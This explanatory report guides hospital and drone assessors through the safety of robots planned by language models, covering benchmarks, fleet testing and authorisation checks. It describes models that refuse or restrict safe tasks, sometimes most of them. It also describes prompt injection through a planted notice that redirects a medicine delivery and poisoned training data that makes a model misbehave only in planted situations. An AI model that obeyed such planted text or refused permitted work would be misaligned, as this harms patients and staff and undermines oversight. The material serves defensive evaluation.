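*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports a better result for search missions planned from a single instruction. Its simulated swarm located the incident in 95.7% of 255 missions and failed in about 11. This figure, like the 93.3% for a commander, measures whether drones found something, so an assessor shouldn't accept it as a collision rate. For deliveries of parcels and hospital supplies, a language model can interpret the request, but there is little reason to have it negotiate the traffic, because an ordinary scheduling program can assign routes and produce a plan that another program can check.

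### Traffic management for drones

Several delivery companies may want to fly above the same street. Drone traffic management, often called UTM, lets them share their plans before take-off. Each operator describes its flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. The service compares these with the plans it already has. If two flights would occupy the same block at the same time, one of them has to change its route, height or departure time.

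Under the rules for U-space, the European Union's drone traffic management system, the earlier request takes precedence when two conflicting flights have the same priority. In the United States, the proposed Part 108 rules would have the FAA certify the companies that provide traffic management services.

Each reservation needs a margin because drones don't always fly on schedule. At 15 m/s, a drone flies the length of a 300 m street in 20 seconds, but a ten-second delay puts it 150 m behind its planned position. If each flight reserves the street for one minute, 60 drones an hour can use one height band. Shorter reservations allow more flights but leave less room for delay.

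During the flight, the service can warn other operators if a drone leaves its reserved airspace. A language model that changes the drop point mid-flight could send the drone outside that airspace, so the autopilot should reject the new route until the service has approved it. The drone still needs a detect-and-avoid system for helicopters that have filed no flight plan.

If the traffic service fails, operators should stop all take-offs. Drones already in the air can usually finish their approved flights, provided that each has its plan on board and other operators keep treating its blocks as occupied. Sending every drone straight home may be worse, because they would leave their approved routes and converge on the depot. If 20 drones arrive together at one landing pad and each needs a minute to land, the last has to wait 19 minutes, possibly longer than its battery lasts. Operators that share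 one traffic service also share its faults, such as a wrong map or a clock that is ten seconds slow.

### Tests for the whole group

An assessor should ask for tests with the largest number of machines the operator plans to use. Most of these tests can begin in simulation, but some have to use real machines and the building's own network. On a hospital ward, staff could fill the corridor with the permitted number of robots and time how long it takes to push a bed through. They should also make every robot request help at the same time and record how long the last one waits.

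Updates should go out in stages, with a way to return to the old version. If an update causes a dangerous fault once in 1,000 robot-hours, one robot running day and night for a week has about a 15% chance of revealing it, while five running day and night for four weeks have about a 97% chance. The remaining robots should keep the old version meanwhile, which also tests whether the two versions work together. Staging won't catch a fault that depends on a particular date or on every robot having the new version, so the hospital still needs a plan for losing all its robots at once.

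To test loss of communications, the tester should cut the link to the whole group at its busiest time and record where every machine ends up. Partial failures need separate tests, because a machine that detects a dead link may not detect a link that delivers messages two seconds late. The tester can delay, drop and repeat messages, then restore the link and check that the machines don't all restart together or carry out old commands.

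A group-wide stop needs different actions for different machines. Ward robots should move clear of doors and beds before they sit down, unless the movement itself is the danger. Drones must not cut their motors. The command should first block new take-offs, then have each drone hold its position or continue to a safe waiting area, and finally land them one by one at sites that people have surveyed. Waymo did something similar with its cars in San Francisco, telling them to pull over and then returning them to their depots in waves.

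The operator also has to show that the batteries last long enough for every drone to land. If 12 drones share three landing places and each landing takes 90 seconds, the last drone is down after six minutes. If two of the places are blocked, it is down after 18 minutes. The tester should therefore trigger the stop when batteries are low, one landing place is occupied and some drones have lost their link. Those drones can't receive the command, so their stored lost-link routes must keep them away from the drones that are landing. The command link also needs protection from intruders, who could ground the whole fleet with a false command.

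## Testing whether the model recognises a dangerous action

Contact tests can't detect failures of decision safety. For example, a care robot might pour boiling water slowly and accurately into a mug while a resident's fingers are over the rim. A household robot might store bleach next to the flour because that shelf has space, or hand a bottle of tablets to a four-year-old who asked for it.

A filter that rejects instructions with dangerous words wouldn't prevent these mistakes. "Pour the tea", "put the shopping away" and "get me that bottle" all sound harmless, while "kill the lights" sounds worse than it is. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example "Place down the knife, a child is nearby". The speaker has even pointed out the danger. If the robot leaves the knife on the table, the child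 can reach it, but if the robot puts it in a drawer and closes the drawer, the child is safer. A test therefore has to examine the actions that the model chooses. (Instructions that somebody words deliberately to get around the model's safeguards are a separate problem.)

Suppose a nurse asks the ward robot to put a box of gloves on a bedside table, and a patient's oxygen tube lies across the table. The model may overlook the tube. It may mention the tube in its reasoning and still put the box on it. Or it may refuse to approach any bed with an oxygen tube, even if the tube is well out of the way. Each failure needs a different fix, so an assessor should ask for separate results on how often the model misses hazards, how often it identifies a hazard but acts unsafely anyway, and how often it refuses safe requests.

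### What the main tests ask of a model

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called DESPITE, which works entirely in text. The model receives a goal, a list of possible actions and facts such as "a child is near the table", and it writes a complete plan. A program then checks the plan step by step against danger rules that the model never sees. One rule might add a point to a danger count if the robot puts a knife on a table near a child. The plan passes only if it reaches the goal with a count of zero. Because the rules are fixed, the same plan always gets the same mark.

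*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pictures taken from AI-generated videos of robots in homes, workplaces, clinics and public places. Each task shows either one picture or a sequence of two to eight. The model chooses whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. In the sequence tasks, it can also choose to recover from a failed attempt or hand over to a person. It then has to identify the hazard and propose the next action. GPT-5 marks these explanations, and its marks agreed with those of human experts on 93.7% of a sample of single-picture answers.

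*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model direct a simulated household robot one step at a time, with new pictures after each step. This matters because some hazards appear only during the task. For example, a dirty plate becomes visible only after the robot opens the cabinet. The test also checks the order of the steps. If the robot puts an apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, the model fails, even though the final scene looks clean.

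Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, created the ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The model reads about a situation, sometimes with a picture, and judges whether an instruction is undesirable, but it doesn't make a plan. The researchers generated many of the situations from American hospital records of injuries.

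| Test | What the model receives | What the model produces | Size | Did a robot move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESPITE (Zhang and colleagues) | Text | Its own complete plan | 12,279 tasks; 23 models | No |
| EmbodiSafety (Cui and colleagues) | Text with generated pictures or sequences | A response, the hazard and the next action | 1,632 tasks; 16 existing models | No |
| IS-Bench (Lu and colleagues) | Text and pictures from a simulator | Its own plan, step by step | 161 scenarios with 388 risks | Only in simulation |
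| First ASIMOV (Sermanet and colleagues) | Text, sometimes with a picture | A judgement of a given instruction | 2,273 test instructions, 1,140 of them with human labels | Not in the scored tests |

Google DeepMind has since published two more versions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) adds video and the limits of the particular robot, such as an arm that can carry at most 10 kg. ASIMOV-Agentic (2026) is closer to what a ward robot's planner does. According to Google DeepMind, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a protective stop when a person is too close or hardware fails, holds back tasks that the VLA probably can't perform, and asks for help when an instruction is unclear.

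The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google released ASIMOV-Agentic along with Gemini Robotics ER 2. Google calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robot model and says it is better at stopping when someone comes close. A hospital considering a robot that uses this model should ask for its score on each of the four abilities, because a high average could hide a poor result on protective stops.

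### Failing to see the hazard

*IS-Bench* gives the clearest evidence that models often overlook hazards. With only a general reminder to consider safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the household tasks, but only 33.8% safely. It met 61.5% of the safety conditions that arose during its plans. This rose to 91.2% when it was told exactly which conditions to meet, so it could usually act on a hazard that had been pointed out.

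In IS-Bench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% of the safety conditions that apply after an action, such as turning off a stove after cooking, but only 30.3% of those that apply beforehand, such as moving a bottle of oil away from the stove. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later precautions from its record of what it has done, but must examine the scene to identify the earlier ones. About three-quarters of the risks in IS-Bench call for the later precautions, so the overall score may overstate how safe a model would be in a ward where most hazards, such as an oxygen tube on a table, are present before the robot acts.

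The text in DESPITE states the relevant facts, but models still chose dangerous plans. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a workable plan in 0.4% of tasks but produced dangerous plans in more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best on safety, with 81.4% of its workable plans avoiding every danger, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

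The researchers picked tasks that had proved difficult in other model tests, so these rates don't describe everyday work. DESPITE results also don't show whether a model overlooked a danger or ignored it. A real robot must also detect the child near the table, and its surroundings contain more distractions. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, the rate of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

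Models had particular trouble with social rather than physical dangers, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. Social dangers made up 18.4% of the tasks that all seven models in a comparison group completed safely, but 40% of the tasks that none of them completed safely. A sensor can measure the effects of a hot surface or a spill, but a robot has to infer that it should wait when a doctor is giving a family bad news behind a half-open door.

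### Seeing the hazard and handling it badly

EmbodiSafety tests separately whether a model chooses the right kind of response, identifies the hazard and proposes a suitable action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall result. Of every 100 single-picture tasks, it got about 56 completely right. In 27 it chose the wrong kind of response, and in 3 it chose the right kind but misidentified the hazard. In the remaining 14 it identified the hazard correctly but proposed an unsuitable action or inadequate precautions.

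The models also made mistakes with precautions in the sequences. Of the cases that needed precautions, where the model had already chosen the right response and identified the hazard, Claude Opus 5.5 still mishandled 20.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mishandled 27.1%.

The marking is fairly lenient here, because an answer can pass if it lists only half of the required precautions. If a ward robot had to keep a cup away from an electrical socket and wait for the patient to move her hand, it could pass by listing only one of these. For its own tests, the hospital should require every precaution that a patient's safety depends on.

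### Refusing or restricting safe tasks

A model that never does anything would avoid every dangerous action, so EmbodiSafety also includes tasks that are safe to perform as requested. The leading models often refused these tasks, asked an unnecessary question or took an unnecessary precaution. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 49.2% of them when shown a single picture and 42.1% when shown a sequence.

Attempts to make models safer can make this problem worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples. Its rate of fully correct answers rose by more than 14 percentage points on both kinds of task. In the sequences, it no longer went ahead when it should have done something else, such as refuse or take precautions, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks.

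Adding safety instructions to the prompt can also reduce the number of tasks a model completes. In IS-Bench, asking GPT-4o to list the risks before planning reduced the share of tasks it completed from 81.3% to 53.8%, while the share it completed safely stayed at 33.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share completed safely rose from 42.5% to 52.5%, with only a small drop in the total completed. A supplier that adds such a prompt should therefore report both the share of tasks completed and the share completed safely, for the model that the robot uses.

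### Whether larger and newer models do better

Size improves planning much more than it improves safety. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely (S) is close to the product of two other shares:

S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks for which the model produces a workable plan. SI, or safety intention, is the share of tasks in which its actions avoid danger, whether or not the plan would work.

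F rises from 0.5% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to 52.5% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, but SI rises only from 41.4% to 52%. By the formula, safe completions increase from 0.2% to about 27%, almost entirely because more of the plans work. A supplier could present this as a large gain in safety, although the larger model still chooses dangerous actions in nearly half of the tasks.

All 18 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, had an SI between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models reached 71% to 81%. Their training may explain the difference, but their makers haven't published enough detail to confirm this. Zhang and colleagues accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

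EmbodiSafety includes newer models. These are its results for single pictures:

| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead when it should not have | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 5.7% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 20.8% | 46.0% | 22.3% |
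| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 24.1% | 0.4% | 82.6% |

The newer Google and OpenAI models restrict fewer safe tasks than their predecessors, but they more often go ahead when they shouldn't. They have improved at identifying hazards but less at handling them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response but misidentified the hazard in 7.6% of tasks, compared with 3.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both Gemini models proposed the wrong action or too few precautions in about 17% of tasks, after getting everything else right.

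In the sequences, GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse overall than GPT-5.5, with 57.2% fully correct answers compared with 60.9%. It restricted fewer safe tasks, but its rate of wrongly going ahead was 7%, up from 1.8% for GPT-5.5. A hospital shouldn't assume that updating to the newest model makes its robot safer.

The models in the table may also differ from those used in robots. RoboBrain 2.0, a model built for robots, has a 7-billion-parameter version that a manufacturer could run on board more easily than a frontier model. In the sequences, it went ahead in 88.3% of the cases where it should have refused, asked a question, taken precautions or sought human help. The assessor therefore needs results for the exact model and version in the robot, and for any smaller model that takes over when the connection fails.

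### Robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues also tested robot constitutions, lists of plain-language rules that developers add to a model's instructions. A language model wrote most of these rules after describing hypothetical dangerous situations. One rule forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

The researchers then had a model look for situations where a rule would give a bad result and amend the rule. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being could prevent life-saving surgery, so the amended law refers to minimising harm instead.

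With the best constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% without a constitution. Both figures average normal operation with an adversarial test that prompts the model to treat good as bad. In normal operation alone, the constitution raised agreement only from 83.6% to 87.7%. It was also about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a better compromise for people who have to read the rules.

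In a live demonstration over a video call, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, which it classified as a fragile item. A rule can therefore cause needless refusals if the model misinterprets it.

Written rules can still help a hospital, because nurses can read them, question them and adapt them to the ward. For example, a factory might want its robot to freeze whenever people are near, but a ward robot with that rule could rarely reach a patient's bed. Like the prohibitions in the robot's job description, the rules should be specific enough to test, such as "call a nurse if a patient asks for medicine" rather than "minimise harm". Even with good rules, the model may misread a rule or the scene. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

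### Discriminatory and unlawful actions

A model can also make harmful decisions based on who a person is. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested this with sentences that a robot's software might send to a language model. One sentence was about whether a factory robot should have low, medium or high trust in a person. They changed only the description of the person and compared the probabilities the model gave each answer.

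These bias tests used text alone and covered two models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. Mistral 7B gave a high probability to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people as a high security risk. GPT-3.5 also chose a sad facial expression for a robot meeting a blind person, which disabled people may find demeaning.

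The researchers deliberately included personal details that had nothing to do with the task. A robot could pick up such details from conversation or infer them from camera images. On the ward, they could affect which of two patients the robot helps first or how far it stands from someone's bed. The simplest precaution is to withhold personal details from the planner unless it needs them for the task.

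In another set of tests, Azeem and colleagues found that models accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including taking away someone's mobility aid. EmbodiSafety provides a partial check on newer models. When a task had a harmful goal, Claude Opus 5.5 never simply went ahead, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.4% of single-picture cases and 1.3% of sequences. But RoboBrain 2.0, a 7-billion-parameter model made for robots, went ahead in 83.5% of such sequences.

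These newer results don't show whether a model discriminates, because EmbodiSafety doesn't compare how it treats different groups of people. The findings on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are too old to predict how a current model would behave, but they justify repeating the test on whichever model the robot uses.

### What a benchmark score means on a ward

A good benchmark score is evidence only that a particular version of a model usually makes acceptable choices in situations like those in the test, when given a clear description or picture. A hospital can use the benchmark to reject a weak model early, but a good score doesn't show that the robot's cameras will detect a transparent tube or that its VLA will carry out a good plan correctly.

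The test situations may also differ from those on the ward. IS-Bench simulates only the changes the robot causes, so nobody walks in halfway through a task. EmbodiSafety's pictures come from a video generator. Some of its answers also depend little on the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-picture tasks fully right when it received only the instruction, compared with 50.3% when it received everything.

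To interpret an error rate, the hospital needs an estimate of how often hazards occur. Suppose 1% of the ward robot's 60 daily deliveries involve a hazard that calls for precautions or help, and the model performs as Claude Opus 5.5 did on single pictures. The model would wrongly go ahead about once every 36 days and needlessly restrict about 29 safe deliveries a day.

The real numbers could be very different, because the benchmark wasn't designed to imitate a ward. But the calculation shows why the hospital should count needless interruptions as well as dangerous actions. Nurses who receive dozens of pointless questions a day may start approving every request without checking it.

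### Building a test set for one site

The hospital can start from the hazard table it made earlier when it writes its own tests. For each row, the assessor writes down the robot's task, the dangerous action, the condition that makes it dangerous, who could be hurt and what a safe robot would do instead. The entries in DESPITE are similar but also state assumptions, such as that the camera can read labels, and the hospital has to check these on the real robot.

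The assessor then turns each row into several cases that differ in one important detail. This is how it might work for the row in which somebody has put potassium chloride in the saline bin:

| Case | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Visible hazard | The potassium chloride label faces the camera | Leave the bag, report it and find saline elsewhere |
| Hidden hazard | The label faces away | Check the label or barcode before leaving the room |
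| Late hazard | Somebody swaps the bags while the robot is turning round | Check again before taking the bag |
| Safe counterpart | The bin contains only saline | Deliver it without asking for help |
| Distraction | The shelf also holds 20 unrelated items | Same as for the visible hazard |
| Different speaker | A visiting child asks for the bag | Call a nurse |

The test needs the safe counterpart because a robot that refused every delivery would otherwise get a perfect score. The hospital should also repeat some cases, changing only the description of the patient, to reveal any unequal treatment.

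The drone operator can use the same method. For a customer's written instruction to "leave it by the gate", one test case should have only a garden gate nearby and another should also have a school gate. In the second case, the drone should choose a surveyed drop point at the customer's house or ask for clarification. A third case could add children in the street, and the drone should then wait or turn back.

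Nurses who know the ward should write the correct responses independently and compare them before anyone sees the model's answers. Even experts sometimes disagree. When three additional experts reviewed a sample from EmbodiSafety, their majority view matched the official response in 94% of single-picture cases and 91.7% of sequences. If two nurses disagree about whether the robot may enter a room during a family visit, the hospital needs a clearer rule before it can test the robot fairly.

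The results should include separate counts of hazards the robot overlooked, hazards it identified but handled badly, and safe tasks it restricted. To check whether the robot overlooked a hazard, the tester can use a separate run to ask it to list the dangers in the scene. Describing a danger correctly isn't enough for a pass, because the robot may then act differently. Plans vary, so each case needs repeated runs, and the number depends on how rare a failure the hospital wants to detect.

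The hospital should keep some of the cases secret from the supplier so nobody can tune the model to them. It can first run the whole set with text and photographs from the ward, which is cheap, and then stage the most serious cases with the real robot. Staff can use empty bags with real labels, lukewarm water instead of boiling, and a dummy hand over the mug. These trials can reveal failures that testing the model alone would miss, such as a camera that can't read a wrinkled label or an arm that starts pouring before the planner has checked for the hand.

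## Protecting the machine from intruders and harmful instructions

Most tests of decision safety use instructions from people who mean no harm. A robot that passes these tests may still obey a stranger or a notice taped to a door. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety, which deals with random faults and hazards, from security, which deals with deliberate interference.

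A ward robot that falls at random might land on a bed once in 22 years, but an intruder who controls it can choose when it falls and on which bed, and might do the same with every robot in the fleet. Failure rates are little help in estimating this risk, so the hospital has to identify the ways an intruder could gain control and find a protection against each.

Researchers have taken over humanoid robots in demonstrations. Others have got commercial robots to accept harmful instructions, according to *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers.

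### The ways in

| Way in | What could happen | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's or a nurse's own words | Somebody talks the model into a job it should refuse | A check on each action, whatever the wording |
| Text or speech nearby | The robot treats a notice as an order and takes a drug to the wrong room | Notices and overheard speech can't change the job |
| Training data | The model behaves well in tests but dangerously in a situation that somebody planted | Records of where the data came from; limits outside the model |
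| Phone app and radio links | A stranger drives the robot, or false satellite signals lead the drone off its route | Individual logins, encrypted links, a second way to determine position |
| The maker's cloud | Somebody watches through the cameras of many robots or sends them all orders | A permission check for each robot; local limits that the cloud can't change |
| Update channel | One false update changes the whole fleet | Signed updates, released in stages |

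A fault in the maker's cloud can affect thousands of people at once. Fortune (2026) reports that a man who wanted to steer his own robot vacuum found that the maker's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched and listened inside strangers' homes, but he reported the fault instead. A hospital can check for such a fault by asking the supplier for two accounts, each with one robot, and trying to reach the second robot from the first account.

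Training data is harder for a buyer to check. Gong and colleagues found that defences for the model often require access to its internal values, which a maker may not share. They also found that many defences act only where the harm appears. For example, a monitor may block a dangerous movement but leave the tampered model in place, and the model may produce the movement again on the next delivery.

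### Authorising each action

Dangerous actions can get past a word filter, and a check that covers only the robot's movements can miss actions nobody authorised. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a robot taking medicine to nurse station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying the station is closed and all packages should go to station 103. The robot could reach station 103 without hitting anyone, so a physical safety check would approve the trip, even though nobody with authority had changed the destination.

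Chepuri and Srivastava therefore treat everything the model produces as an untrusted suggestion, which an ordinary program has to authorise. On the ward, this could work as follows:

1. Software turns the nurse's request into a short form that states the robot, the item, the destination, the permitted rooms and a deadline. A language model may fill in the form, but the nurse has to confirm it.
2. The system adds a digital signature, which makes any later change to the form detectable.
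3. The model proposes an action, such as entering room 4.
4. The program compares the action with the form. If a detail is missing or different, the program refuses the action and can ask the nurse.
5. A separate check, such as a runtime monitor, determines whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both checks approve.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 trials with text planted to change the job. The two language models they tested followed the planted text in 109 trials, and the program rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. They also wrote 11 unauthorised but physically harmless actions by hand. A safety check alone allowed all 11, while the two checks together blocked all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions.

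These tests involved no robot or simulator. The perfect score is also unsurprising, because a program that compares two room numbers should be right every time. Errors are more likely to come from the program's inputs. The nurse may confirm the wrong room, or the robot may register its position as room 4 when it is in room 6. If the patient moves after the nurse has signed, the program will still require the old room. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination, such as a series of deliveries that fills a doorway with boxes.

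If each confirmation takes 10 seconds, confirming 60 deliveries takes the staff 10 minutes a day. That seems acceptable, as long as the nurses keep reading the forms.

### Knowing who gave an instruction

During one delivery, the robot receives information from a nurse, its sensors, notices and people talking nearby. Chepuri and Srivastava label each piece of information with its source and specify which sources may change which details. These rules would suit the ward:

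| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| A nurse who has logged in | Start, change or cancel a delivery |
| A senior nurse | Approve an exception |
| The robot's position sensors | Update its recorded position |
| Notices and overheard speech | Describe the surroundings or prompt a question |
| The language model | Propose the next action |
| Anyone within reach or earshot | Stop the robot, but not restart it |

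Under these rules, the notice about station 103 would make the robot ask a nurse, who could sign a new destination if the station really was closed. The robot would have to wait for her answer, so someone could still delay it by repeatedly putting up false notices. A prankster could also keep stopping it, but the hospital should accept that nuisance because a patient in danger can't be expected to log in before stopping the robot.

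The rules don't help if somebody steals a nurse's badge or if an authorized nurse intends harm. The system can require a second person's approval for unusual actions, but that delays the job and takes up another nurse's time.

Similarly, a customer's delivery note shouldn't be able to add a drop point to those already surveyed or change the flight height.

A good test checks that the robot ignores a false, unsigned notice that changes its destination and obeys a genuine, signed order that makes the same change. The hospital will probably have to run this test itself, because Gong and colleagues found that few studies of defences measure how much those defences reduce usefulness.

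### Least privilege, for as long as it is needed

Least privilege means giving each person, program or machine only the permissions that its current job requires. The ward robot needs to open the supply room during a delivery, but it doesn't need to open the drug cupboard, read patient records or record video. The same applies to the model's tools, the software functions it can call. If the model has no tool for unlocking the drug cupboard, it can't unlock it, whatever instructions it receives.

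The lock itself should enforce the limit, because tampered software in the robot could bypass the robot's own rules. The permission should also expire when the delivery ends.

Least privilege makes the robot less flexible. If cleaners close its usual corridor, it has to wait until somebody authorises a detour. The hospital may be tempted to avoid such delays by giving it permanent access to every door, which would remove the protection that limited access provides. Least privilege also can't prevent harm from permissions the job needs, such as permission to carry a heavy bag over a patient.

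A permission can go out of date while a machine is moving. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated excavators in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*. Their program checks permission when it approves a movement and again just before the movement starts. None of 552 attack cases led to an unauthorised movement, and all 120 normal cases went ahead. The program typically took half a millisecond per case. A simpler version that did its full check only at approval let 120 unauthorised movements through.

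A version that was too strict, requiring the machine's position to match the approved one exactly, stopped every attack but also refused 24 of the 120 normal cases because the excavator had drifted by 4 mm.

In further simulations, the program kept checking permission 100 times a second during the movement. When the operator closed a site while an excavator was dumping soil there, up to 0.33 m³ still landed in the site, compared with 1.23 m³ without these checks. The excavator took up to 6.3 seconds to settle if the program froze its target position in mid-swing, compared with 2.1 seconds for a planned stop.

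A humanoid that loses its permission mid-step likewise needs to stop in a way that keeps it balanced. The simulation paused while the software calculated the excavator's stop, but a real robot would keep moving during the calculation. The supplier therefore has to measure the calculation delay on the robot itself.

### Signed updates and separate networks

With signed updates, the maker signs each version with a secret key, and the robot installs only versions whose signature it can verify. The robot should also refuse old versions with known faults, unless an update goes wrong and a return to the previous version is approved. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of many connected products will have to provide security updates.

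The main drawback is that the hospital depends on the maker. It can't repair the software itself, and if the maker goes out of business, the updates stop. A signature shows only that an update was signed with the maker's key. It doesn't protect the ward from an honest mistake, a stolen key or a maker that means harm, so updates still have to go out in stages.

Putting the robots on a separate network keeps an infected laptop on the guest Wi-Fi from reaching them, and keeps someone who has broken into a robot from reaching patient records. But the robots may need connections to the lifts, the doors and the maker's cloud, and each connection is another possible way in. The hospital's IT staff have to list the permitted connections, block the rest and update the list when the supplier changes something.

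A separate network doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through the permitted cloud connection or connects to the robot's Bluetooth from the corridor. Gong and colleagues report that even when a robot's messages are encrypted, their size and timing can reveal when it is working and sometimes what it is doing.

### A record that shows tampering

After an incident, the hospital needs a log of what the model proposed, which source prompted it and why the program allowed it. An intruder may try to delete these records. Any ordinary log can be altered, but it can be designed to reveal alterations.

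In the design by Chepuri and Srivastava, each entry includes a short digital fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If somebody changes one entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The system also has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere else, or an intruder could remove the last hour of entries without leaving a gap.

The log doesn't prevent harm, and it preserves any errors in the information it receives, such as a wrong position for the robot. A full log of what the robot saw would also compromise privacy, because it would include patients in bed. The hospital can keep the pictures in a protected store, delete them after a short period, and put only their digital fingerprints in the log. Investigators could then check whether a surviving picture is genuine, but they couldn't recover a deleted one.

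### The American restrictions on foreign robots

Signatures, logins and logs don't provide much protection against the maker, which holds the signing key and runs the cloud. The United States has tried to address this risk by restricting where robots come from. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC (2026) acted on a finding by national security agencies that others could use such robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

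According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, the category covers networked mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg). It excludes fixed arms, medical devices and drones, although foreign drones have had their own entry on the list since December 2025. A humanoid that only fetches supplies probably isn't a medical device, so a new foreign model for the ward would be covered.

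A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. An American company's robot can therefore count as foreign. The listing applies to every other country, but Constantin (2026) argues in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* that its real target is China, whose companies make most humanoids.

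There are several exemptions:

| Exemption | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Models authorised before the listing | Import, sale and use can continue, but the hardware has to stay the same |
| Software updates | Authorised robots can receive them until at least 1 January 2029 |
| Federal government | Its purchases and use are unaffected |
| Hardware waiver | Intel can modify automated vehicles in its factories for one year |
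| Conditional approval | The Department of War can clear a robot or a whole class of robots |

The FCC granted Intel's waiver on 22 October. According to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), it was the first hardware waiver for robots, and the nature of the changes is confidential. The first conditional approvals went to the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse-robot maker ANSCER in September. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more companies approved by 26 October, whose products include a floor cleaner and automated warehouse vehicles. It also lists a delivery drone from the Irish company Manna, approved under the separate entry for drones.

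The restrictions make most sense as a defence against a government that can pressure a robot's maker. If that maker sent a harmful update, the robot would accept it as genuine. A hospital can't rule this out by inspecting the robot, because the software can change the day after the inspection. Keeping such makers out of the market removes the risk, at least for new models.

But the models already on sale stay connected to the same makers. Stopping their updates would close one route for remote control but leave known security faults unrepaired. The government chose to let the updates continue. That seems reasonable for robots people already own, but it means the listing does little for now against espionage through them.

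The listing also doesn't address ordinary bad security. According to Deseret News (2026), the FCC's summary of the finding cites an incident in early 2026 in which somebody remotely accessed robots in "homes around the world". This is probably the robot vacuum case, in which a server didn't check who owned which robot. An American company could make the same mistake. The test for a foreign product depends on where it was made and the cost of its parts, so it wouldn't detect a shared password or an unprotected Bluetooth connection.

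A conditional approval doesn't show that a robot is secure enough for a hospital ward. Applicants have to describe their ownership and supply chain and plan to move production to the United States. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* (2026) reports that some products also face further vetting, but the purpose is to judge risks to national security and the safety of Americans in general. The hospital still has to find out whether a visitor could take control of the robot in the corridor. It should run the same security tests wherever the robot was made, including a full shift with the maker's cloud disconnected.

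## Safeguards that work even when the model is wrong

An authorised action can still injure somebody. Once a nurse has approved a delivery to room 4, the program that checks permissions lets the robot go there, even if its VLA is about to steer it into a patient in the doorway. The robot therefore needs a safeguard that prevents the collision whether or not the VLA has detected the patient.

### A capable controller with a simple backup

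Engineers usually use an arrangement called runtime assurance, which has three parts. The primary controller does the job. On the ward, this is the planner and the VLA, which are capable but too complex for anyone to verify. The backup controller does so little, perhaps only slowing the robot down and keeping it standing, that engineers can verify it thoroughly. The runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the primary controller's commands while the machine runs. It passes them on while they are safe and switches to the backup before they can cause harm. This switching design is called the Simplex architecture.

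The primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software was monitoring its path and needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying. The software rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

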